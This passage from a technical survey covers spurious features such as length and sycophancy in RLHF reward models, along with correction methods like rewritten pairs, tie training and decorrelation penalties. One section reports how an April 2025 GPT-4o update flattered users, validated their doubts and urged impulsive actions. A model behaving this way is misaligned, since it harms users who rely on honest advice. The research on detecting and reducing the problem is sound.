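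Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% also comes from harm ratings of single prompts, so it doesn't estimate how many preference pairs would flip. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their result still gives developers a reason to apply the same filter to training and test annotators, or to report results with and without it, because a change in filtering could otherwise look like a change in what people want.

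### Whether choices change over time

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters did not know which models they were judging. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

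This is reassuring for training on preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the choice between two responses, not absolute labels such as "acceptable" or "bad", whose meanings change from month to month. But people could come to care less about length and more about something else while the model rankings stay the same. The Arena data includes response lengths, so researchers could test this directly.

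Other evidence on the effect of time is mixed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. The participants preferred models fine-tuned on the old PRISM choices to the same model without that training, so the pooled preferences were still at least partly useful. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on individuals' earlier answers. In three of four settings, the models' errors for participants with unstable preferences grew as the number of questions between training and test increased.

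### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account, adds that the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

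Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and launched the new version based on the user results.

The two accounts show that OpenAI added the thumbs signal, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that OpenAI's tests with users did not reveal the problem. How much the thumbs data contributed is unclear, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, and no measurement of how often agreeable responses received a thumbs-up.

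Other research makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that chosen responses validated the user only slightly more on average than rejected ones, often where agreement was appropriate. Yet in *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on pooled human choices made models more sycophantic and verbose, and people rewarded those traits in short evaluations.

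If OpenAI is right, users still approved of agreeable responses at deployment, but their approval was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted the model to do for them. New preference labels would therefore not have revealed the failure. A developer also needs some labels that measure the intended outcome directly, such as whether a response correctly challenged a mistaken user.

### Building a shifted test set

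Randomly held-out pairs come from the same annotators, source models and months as the training pairs. A more useful test uses pairs that differ from the training pairs in one of these at a time, and then in all three.

Developers can test the feature on new annotators by holding out all of a person's pairs together and also recruiting some people from outside the original pool, ideally intended users. To test it on new source models, they can remove every pair containing a chosen model from training, then test on pairs where that model wrote both responses, because a deployed reward model usually ranks candidates from a single policy. Choices between such responses can be hard to predict. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, feature weights estimated from responses by different models predicted only 54.8% of choices between two responses from the same model. To test the feature on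 a new period, developers can train on pairs collected before a cut-off date and test on later ones. Asking people to judge a fixed set of pairs again in each period helps separate changes in the judges from changes in the prompts and responses.

Many datasets do not allow all of these checks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that timestamps are often available but annotator identifiers are less reliable. Jha could not use PRISM to compare annotators because only one person rated each conversation.

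Within each test set, the developer should separate the pairs where people preferred the longer response from those where they preferred the shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies this split to AI judges and measures length bias by the gap in accuracy between the two groups. It also shows why overall accuracy can mislead. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but they did only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

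The next table shows how a report might look, with invented results.

| Test set | Longer response preferred | Accuracy when longer preferred | Accuracy when shorter preferred | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70.0% |
| New annotators | 58% | 78% | 55% | 68.3% |
| New source model | 52% | 76% | 52% | 64.5% |
| Later period | 59% | 79% | 54% | 68.8% |
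| All three changed | 40% | 76% | 50% | 60.4% |

Overall accuracy falls by 9.6 points from the first row to the last. If accuracy within each column had stayed at 80% and 55%, the change in preferences alone would have reduced overall accuracy to 65%. So about half of the fall comes from the reversed relation between the feature and preference, and the rest comes from lower accuracy on both kinds of pair.

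Labelling mistakes can produce a gap between the two accuracy columns even if the reward model has no length bias. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs and annotators choose wrongly 20% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match 86% of the labels favouring the longer response but only 73% of those favouring the shorter one. Taking the majority of three independent labels per pair would shrink this gap from 13 points to about 8.

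The number of fresh labels depends on how large a reversal the developer wants to detect. Let $p$ be the true share of pairs at deployment in which people prefer the longer response. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference from an even split, the number of labels needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{0.5 - p}\right)^2$$

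If the longer response won 60% of the time in training and wins only 40% at deployment, $n$ is 194. Detecting a milder reversal, to 45%, requires about 780 labels. Showing that the relation has vanished requires a precise estimate near 50%, which needs about 385 labels for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

These figures assume independent labels, but labels from the same person tend to be correlated. If each person labels ten pairs and the correlation between their labels is 0.05, the number of labels required rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.05 = 1.45$, from 194 to about 280, which takes 28 people. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the developer needs about 350 comparisons to get that many labels.

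Detecting a fall in the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 60% between two test sets requires about 356 labeled pairs in each set, and that many for each subset the developer wants to compare separately. The labels for length also have to cover each main type of prompt, since a preference for longer how-to answers could hide a new preference for shorter answers to factual questions. A developer who can collect only 350 comparisons would learn more by using them all on the type of prompt where such a reversal would do the most harm than by spreading them over six types.

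## Changing the training data: rewritten pairs, neutral pairs and ties

If fresh labels show that people at deployment no longer prefer longer answers, the most direct remedy is to change the comparisons the reward model learns from. Developers add pairs in which length varies but does not predict the winner, or in which the longer answer tends to lose, because more pairs like the existing ones would not help.

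Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 training pairs. Adding 100 pairs in which it wins half the time lowers its share to 55%. Adding 20 pairs in which it always loses instead lowers its share to 50%, but another 20 would lower it to 43% and teach the reward model to penalise length. The methods below differ in which kind of pair they add, and even more in how much the developer has to know to build those pairs.

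### When the developer can name the feature

After auditing five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues developed a correction for each. For jargon, they took training pairs in which neither response contained any and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned existing reward models to prefer the original chosen response to the rewritten rejected one. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not be too different from normal conversations.

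On average, the corrected models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the audit pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured answers and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models, barely changed.

Both failures happen because the response with the feature loses in every added pair. The reward models favored structured answers about as much as people did, so a penalty on structure could only move the models away from people's preferences. The loss on these pairs also keeps falling as the penalty grows, so only the other training data limits the penalty. A developer who uses this method should first check that the reward model favors the feature more than people do, and stop when the two agree.

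Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, vary length and content separately. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. A language model writes several versions of A that keep its meaning but match B's length, for example by cutting filler and repetition, and several versions of B that match A's length. If more than half of the comparisons with these versions reverse the original ranking, Kim and colleagues attribute that ranking to length. They then add two kinds of pair:

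- The shortened version of A against B, with B as the winner.
- A against a version of A that has the same length but worse content, such as missing details or wrong facts, with A as the winner.

The second kind trains the reward model to judge content when length doesn't help. Kim and colleagues report less length bias in the reward and more concise answers from the resulting policy.

The label on the first kind of pair is the weak point because no person compares the two answers. B wins because the reward model scores it higher once the lengths match. If the model also gives higher scores to jargon and B contains more of it, the new label reinforces that bias. The shortened answer may also have lost something useful. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to check that the meaning survived, but automatic checks can miss small changes. Having people label at least a sample of the reversed pairs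 would be safer.

*DynaCF* also computes sensitivity scores from rewrites, and uses these scores to change how much each existing pair counts in training. This avoids inventing labels, but it can't add comparisons that the data lacks, such as one with a good short answer when every good answer in the data is long.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

A developer can't rewrite responses to vary a feature that nobody has noticed. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid the need for a list by reusing responses to other prompts. For each prompt, they pick two other prompts at random and borrow the chosen and rejected responses from both. With the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs:

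- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
- Six match two borrowed responses, and these count as ties.

If the prompt asks how to renew a passport, for example, an answer about passports beats a pasta recipe, and a pasta recipe ties with an explanation of income tax. Length cannot predict the winner of the eight mixed pairs. If answers about passports tend to be longer than recipes, the longer response will tend to win when the prompt is about passports and lose when it is about pasta, and over many prompts the two tendencies cancel. The same is true of bold text, emojis, stock opening phrases and anything else that depends only on the response.

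Most of these pairs are too easy to be of much use in training. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie). Adding these pairs increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter probably strengthens the correction, because a reward model that favors longer responses will mostly fail on pairs that match a short relevant answer against a long irrelevant one. In the filtered data, the winning responses were shorter on average than the losing ones.

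The base model was Gemma-2-9b-it. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the difficult chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Best-of-64 selection with the corrected reward returned answers averaging 1,770 characters, down from 2,992. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 57.6% to 63.0%, or from 40.5% to 62.8% after a statistical adjustment for length. Most of the larger gain therefore comes from the answers being shorter, not from the judge liking them more.

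Nearly all of the improvement came from the mixed pairs, and the ties contributed little. Without the ties, a policy trained with DPO on the reward model's choices had an adjusted win rate of 51.7% instead of 52.5%, but it scored slightly higher on a second benchmark, MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that, with the added pairs, features of the response alone no longer affect the label. The proof covers only the labels on the added pairs. The original pairs stay in the training set with their old correlations, so the trained model may still use such features.

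Borrowed responses also cannot correct a feature that depends on the prompt. A pasta recipe neither agrees nor disagrees with someone's opinion of modern art, so the reward model learns nothing about sycophancy from it. The labelling rule could also do harm on dangerous requests, because it ranks a rejected answer that gives the dangerous instructions above an irrelevant but harmless one. The evidence on this is mixed, since accuracy on safety pairs rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in Liu and colleagues' experiment but fell from 77.5% to 74.7% in one later replication.

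### Editing what makes an answer good

That replication comes from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, who propose a method called Crome. It requires a list of the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, but no list of spurious features. The steps are as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the quality attributes that matter for the question.
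2. It rewrites weaker answers to improve one attribute and stronger answers to worsen one. The improved version beats the original, and the original beats the worsened version.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers, both original and edited, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The third step corrects a side effect of the second. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so a pair meant to teach the reward model to prefer clearer answers could also teach it to prefer longer ones. The third step puts the same two answers under a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. Clarity no longer helps there, but the difference in length remains, so the tie label discourages the model from using length.

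The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that score each response separately, all based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained on the same original pairs.

| | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

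Crome's advantage over RRM is mostly in safety, and RRM does better on both kinds of chat. For models that read both responses together, the averages were 81.2% for the baseline, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. Part of this larger lead came from using Gemini to list the attributes and write the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from transferring a larger model's knowledge of good answers to a smaller one.

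Neutral pairs mattered more in Crome than in RRM, which makes sense because RRM's mixed pairs already balance length and Crome's edited pairs do not. Adding any of the kinds of neutral pair that the team tried worked better than using the quality edits alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. For another kind, the team rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected answer's style. These pairs gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes such as paraphrasing or added punctuation upset the ranking.

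Crome's published loss formula, taken literally, rewards the model for widening the score gap between tied responses, although the text describes the opposite. The sign of the tie term is therefore worth checking before implementing the method.

Annotators can also state which attribute decided a comparison. ReCouPLe, a method presented at ICLR 2026, uses written reasons for preferences as extra supervision. A reason such as "it lists the right documents" points to an answer's content rather than its length. However, annotators can be wrong about their own reasons, and someone swayed by length may sincerely call the longer answer "more thorough".

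### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues develop the idea of neutral pairs furthest, in the same paper as the equilibrium theory of spurious weights. Their method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses to the same prompt and labels one as the winner at random. The model trains on these ties as ordinary preference pairs with the usual loss, so no code has to change.

Random labels might seem to teach nothing. To see why they do, let $m$ be the longer response's reward minus the shorter one's. With each response winning half the time, the average loss on the tie is

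$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The expected loss is lowest at $m=0$, where it equals 0.69. At $m=2$ it is 1.13, and the model already gives the longer response a high probability of being preferred. A random label that favours the longer response therefore produces a gradient of only 0.12 towards higher $m$, while one that favours the shorter response produces a gradient of 0.88 towards lower $m$. The average over the two labels is a gradient of 0.38 towards lower $m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ approaches zero.

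How this changes the weights depends on how the two responses differ. If $d$ lists the differences in their features, the gradient of the tie loss is

$$\nabla \ell = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

The responses are equally good, so the quality entry of $d$ is zero and the tie does not directly change the quality weight, only the weights of features that differ. If length has a negative weight, $m$ is negative and the same formula pushes the weight up towards zero. Tie training therefore has a natural stopping point, which is an advantage over training on pairs in which the longer response always loses.

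Adding $\rho$ ties for every ordinary pair changes the equilibrium equation to

$$\big(\Sigma + \rho\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The balanced labels do not change $\mu$. When the only features are one quality feature and length, the only nonzero entry of $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is the average squared difference in length within the ties. The table shows how ties change the weights in the earlier worked example. When ties make up 30% of the new training set, $\rho = 3/7$.

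| Ties added | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 30%, with typical length differences | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| 30%, with length differences twice as large | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0 |

The quality weight rises because the reward model now uses quality to make predictions that it had based on length. In the limit, the weight reaches the value it would have had if the model had no access to length. Ties with large differences in length have more effect than ties with small ones because the difference is squared.

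Theorem 6.2 in the paper extends the result to many features, again for linear rewards with small margins and under an additional stability condition. The shrinkage applies to every feature that varies within the ties, including features that nobody has thought of. It would also apply to partially informative features such as length, so ties would remove whatever real information about quality the reward model was getting from them.

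### The hotel experiment with ties

Moya and colleagues tested this on their invented hotels with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 5,000 ordinary pairs. They built each tie from two hotels of nearly equal quality. In an informative tie, one hotel got the best value of every irrelevant attribute, such as the newest building and the largest lobby, and the other got the worst. They chose at random which hotel got the best values and which one won. In an uninformative tie, the irrelevant attributes followed the small difference in quality, so the two hotels looked much alike.

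The columns show accuracy when the correlation between irrelevant attributes and quality stayed as it was in training, disappeared or reversed.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% ties, all uninformative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 30% ties, a tenth of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
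| 30% ties, all informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The training sets with ties were larger than the one without, but they were all the same size, so extra data cannot explain why informative ties gave results 10 points better than uninformative ones in the last column. When the correlation disappeared rather than reversed, the kind of tie made little difference. In a separate test averaged over five runs, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%, so about half of that gain came with the first 10%.

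The model trained on informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which seems odd. A small leftover weight on the irrelevant attributes could explain this. If those attributes get worse exactly as quality improves, the small weight reduces every margin but reverses none. But if they vary at random, it can make the model prefer a slightly worse hotel because the building is newer. Someone testing a correction should therefore try both shifts, since the reversed one is not always harder.

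The experiment's setup favoured tie training. The researchers had a formula for each hotel's quality and knew which attributes were irrelevant. They varied exactly those attributes in the informative ties, then tested the model on the same ones. No one has yet shown gains of this size on natural preference data, where humans or automated systems have to judge quality and decide which attributes are irrelevant.

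### Who decides that two responses are equally good

The main objection to tie training is that someone has to identify the ties. A judge who favours long answers may call a padded answer equal to a better short one, and the reward model would then be trained to ignore a real difference in quality.

Moya and colleagues reply that the ties need not be exact, as long as differences in quality are small compared with differences in the spurious features. In a linear simulation where the variance in quality within ties was a fiftieth of the variance in spurious features, the spurious weights shrank almost as the theory predicts for that case. Random labels also help, because if the judge had to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers, a slight preference for longer answers would decide many of the choices, and the new pairs would add to the bias they were meant to remove.

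This reply covers errors that are small or unrelated to length, but a consistent bias toward length is more serious. Suppose the judge treats one unit of extra length as worth $b$ units of quality. In the pairs this judge calls tied, the longer response is worse by $b$ units of quality for every unit of extra length. Training pushes the difference in reward on these pairs to zero, and by the equilibrium equation this happens when the weight on length is $b$ times the weight on quality. With enough ties, the reward model learns to trade quality for length at the same rate as the judge.

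In the worked example, the original reward valued a unit of length at half a unit of quality. Ties from a judge with $b = 0.25$ would lower the length weight from 0.040 towards 0.023. Ties from one with $b = 0.5$ would leave it unchanged, and ties from one with $b = 1$ would raise it towards 0.060. So for tie training to help, the judge only needs to be less biased than the current reward model. A developer could meet this requirement by giving judges more time, a checklist or reference answers. Expertise alone may not be enough, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* favoured longer documents too. It is not yet known how much mismatch in quality the method can tolerate with real responses.

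Developers can create some ties without a judge by using a program to add or delete emojis, change bold text to plain or swap a neutral field in a template, all of which leave the content the same. They can also use pairs that they would otherwise discard. When preparing the 700,000 pairs used for RRM, curators deleted pairs with similar scores because their labels were more likely to be wrong. Such pairs could serve as ties, provided that close scores indicate equal quality.

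Pairs of borrowed responses, as in RRM, would be the easiest ties to produce, but the theory does not cover them. A pasta recipe and an explanation of income tax differ in content as well as length, so labeling them a tie can also change the weights for content.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties differ in how much they help. If the reward model already gives both responses the same score, the gradient is zero and training on the tie doesn't change the model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues work out how to choose a small number of useful ties from a large pool.

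They measure reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin, then calculate how much adding a given tie would reduce it. The reduction is the product of two factors. The first is the strength of the tie's push, $\tanh(m/2)$. The second measures whether the push still opposes the current reliance after the remaining weights have adjusted. This second factor can be negative, so an individual tie can increase reliance. In simulations with linear models, the calculation correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties.

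The second factor takes a lot of computation for a language model, and calculating it exactly requires knowing the spurious features. The paper therefore also proposes a rule that uses only the rewards. If the differences within the pool follow a normal distribution with the same shape as those in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a reward difference of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5. The full procedure is to train on the ordinary pairs, score the candidate ties, keep those with the largest reward differences, and retrain from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

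The team tried this on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety dataset. In the safety dataset, they added blue diamond emojis to the responses, usually more to the safe one. Each pool held 2,000 ties. The figures are Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy with the correlation reversed.

| | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest reward differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |
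| All 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 75.5% |

The simple rule did about as well as the full calculation on hotels and better on emojis. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar pattern. On hotels, its accuracy was 12.7% without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with 500 selected ones.

Correcting for emoji with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on pairs that kept the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model no longer used a cue that still worked there.

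Retraining from the original starting point also mattered. When the team instead continued training the already biased hotel model on all the ties, its accuracy with the correlation reversed reached only 80.2%. Its average squared reward difference between equally good hotels, which should have fallen towards zero, rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas retraining from the start brought it down to 0.5. Continued training did better only when there were very few ties.

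Outside such controlled tasks, a large difference in reward between two supposedly equal responses can mean either that the reward model relies on a spurious feature or that it correctly scores the better response higher. In the hotel and emoji pools, a program changed only irrelevant details, so every large difference was a bias. In a pool of ties judged by people, selecting the largest differences would also select the judges' worst mistakes, and training on those would teach the reward model to ignore real quality. However, selection reduces the number of ties to a few hundred, few enough for a second person to check before training.

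## Removing the influence of a named feature

A developer who can measure a feature can address it through the loss, the architecture or the finished score, without changing the preference pairs. Length suits this approach because a program can count tokens with little computation, while someone has to rewrite a pair or judge a tie. But a token count does not show whether the extra tokens were useful. Most of these methods therefore make the reward unrelated to length over a whole dataset, but padding can still affect the reward for individual responses.

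### Two heads, one of them thrown away

An early method of this kind was ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024. An ordinary reward model has one output layer, or head. ODIN puts two on the same network, one for a quality score $r^Q$ and one for a length score $r^L$. In training, the sum of the two scores has to predict people's choices. Afterwards the developer discards the length head and uses $r^Q$ alone. The loss is

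$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\Delta r^Q + \Delta r^L\big) + \lambda_L\Big(\big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,\big|w_Q^\top w_L\big|$$

where $\Delta$ means the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, $\ell$ is length, $\rho$ is the correlation over a training batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the summed score. The second pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. The third discourages the heads from reading the same features.

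This works well if annotators are swayed by length for its own sake, because the length head can account for those choices and the quality head does not have to. It works less well if better answers tend to be longer. Suppose quality $q$ and length $\ell$ each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and people choose on quality alone. The two heads could then settle on

$$r^Q = q - 0.5\,\ell, \qquad r^L = 0.5\,\ell$$

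The sum is $q$, so the predictions are as good as they can be. The quality score has no correlation with length, and the length score correlates with it perfectly. The third term does not prevent this solution if the network can form its own features. But once the developer discards $r^L$, the remaining reward drops by half a point for every standard deviation of extra length, although nobody in this example disliked length. The reward's correlation with quality falls from 1 to 0.87. This would also explain the result by Bu and colleagues described at the start, where splitting the reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

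### Matching rewards at every length

A correlation of zero doesn't show that a reward ignores length. If medium-length answers score well and both short and very long ones score badly, the correlation can be zero even though length matters a great deal. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set a stricter requirement, that the whole distribution of rewards should be the same at every length. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty for each pair of bins whose rewards differ:

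$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions using a kernel $k$, a function that is close to 1 when two rewards are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

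The rewards $a$ and $a'$ come from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ come from $Q$. If long answers score higher than short ones, rewards are more similar within a bin than across bins, and the result is positive. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The paper applies the penalty to the network's internal representation in one part, but to the reward in the final loss. Implementers have to choose between the two, and constraining the representation is stricter.

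Wang and colleagues tested two versions. The unconditional version compares all the responses in one bin with all those in another. The conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

### Marginal and conditional independence

The choice between these versions goes back to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). A developer usually wants the reward to stay the same when only the feature changes, which Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance. Developers can't check it directly without counterfactual pairs, but it implies a pattern in ordinary data that depends on how the feature came to be related to the label. In the next table, $Z$ is the feature, $Y$ is the label (chosen or rejected), and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

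| How feature and label came to be related | Example | What an invariant reward satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| People judge finished responses, and something other than quality links the feature to their choices | Long and short answers are equally good, but annotators are swayed by length | Marginal independence, $r \perp Z$ |
| People judge finished responses, and someone then selects pairs using both the feature and the label | Curators drop pairs in which the shorter answer won | Conditional independence, $r \perp Z \mid Y$ |
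| The label comes first, and someone writes or edits the text to fit it | A program adds a stock phrase mainly to chosen responses | Conditional independence, $r \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The second row also requires that the feature carry no information about quality.

Imposing the wrong condition penalises a good reward model. In the first row, a long answer can be chosen at a lower quality than a short one, so the long answers among the chosen responses are worse on average than the short ones. An accurate reward would reflect that difference, but the conditional penalty would discourage it. In the third row, suppose the program adds the phrase to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, and that an accurate reward gives chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0. Responses with the phrase then average 0.8 and the others 0.2. To make the averages equal, as marginal independence requires,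 the reward has to subtract 0.6 for a phrase that has no effect on quality.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits the third row. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and of the rejected response in the other 20%, then trained policies on the resulting rewards. All 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The order agrees with the table, but the table doesn't explain the size of the difference. A fully enforced unconditional penalty would have made the phrase reduce the reward, and the policy would have stopped using it, so training probably enforced the penalty only in part. The experiment shows that the method can remove a stock phrase, but it is a weak test of sycophancy because the answer suggested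 by the user in these prompts was always correct.

None of the three rows covers an answer that is longer because a good explanation takes more words. In that case quality correlates with length, so enforcing marginal independence also removes some of the reward for quality, as in the ODIN example. Conditional independence does less damage because it allows chosen responses to be both longer and higher-scoring than rejected ones. But the chosen/rejected label is a crude measure of quality. Among chosen responses, the best will still tend to be the longest, and the penalty will still lower their rewards.

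Reward should be independent of length among responses of equal quality, $r \perp \ell \mid q$, which requires a measure of quality other than the label. Ties meet this requirement by construction if the two responses really are equally good. A developer who has only preference labels and token counts cannot impose this condition.

Wang and colleagues' results on length itself do not show how much quality the penalty removes. They trained 60 policies with various settings of the conditional penalty and 56 with an ordinary reward and various length penalties. The first group achieved somewhat better trade-offs between length and win rate. When they ranked 50 responses to each prompt, larger values of $\lambda$ moved shorter responses up the ranking, as intended. However, they did not compare the rankings with human judgements of the same responses, so the results do not show where the correction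 should have stopped.

Their experiments on reviews do show that reducing bias can lower accuracy. They linked positive film reviews to a topic such as acting, trained reward models on the result, and used these to train policies that classified reviews. For reviews that mentioned acting, the conditional penalty reduced the absolute value of a measure of the policy's bias from 20.9 to 7.7, but the policy's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 60.6%. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias only to 13.2, but accuracy rose to 86.2%. Causal structure can't explain this difference, because the topic was in the prompt. Both responses in a pair therefore shared it, and a perfect reward would have satisfied both conditions.

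### Penalties computed across prompts

All of these penalties compare responses to different prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Training can therefore satisfy the penalties by raising or lowering the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, without changing which response scores highest.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with rewards of 1.00 and 1.20, and another has answers of 400 and 500 tokens with rewards of 0.93 and 1.13. The correlation between length and reward over the four answers is only about −0.01, yet the longer answer scores 0.20 higher on both prompts, so best-of-N would choose it each time. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and length before calculating the penalty would make the penalty capture this preference for longer answers. With only two responses per prompt, this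 amounts to penalising the relation between the difference in length and the difference in reward.

The PRISM method of Ye and colleagues, which has no connection with the PRISM dataset, combines a penalty over the batch with a term that works within each pair. It also handles several features at once. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1N\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_i - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho_{\text{batch}}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

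$$K_i = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_c)-\Phi_j(y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the measured value of feature $j$, $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference in it counts as large, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. The last term of the loss is the batch decorrelation penalty, which grows with the squared correlation between the reward and each feature.

The kernel term $K_i$ equals 1 when the chosen and rejected responses have identical features and approaches 0 when they are very different. Subtracting it from the margin increases the loss for matched pairs, so training gives more weight to pairs in which length, for instance, cannot explain the choice. The idea is sensible, but its effect here must have been small. Ye and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ from 0.01 to 0.1 during training and then lowered it to 0.06. Even at 0.1, a perfectly matched pair gets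 at most 10.5% more weight in the gradient than without the term. The decorrelation penalty may therefore have produced most of the effect, though Ye and colleagues do not report results for the two terms separately.

Length and vocabulary were measured with simple rules, and GPT-4o rated sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Including helpfulness is strange, because an assistant's reward model should correlate with it. If the penalty treats helpfulness like the other features, it removes part of what the model is meant to measure. A developer using this method should include only features that have failed a deployment check.

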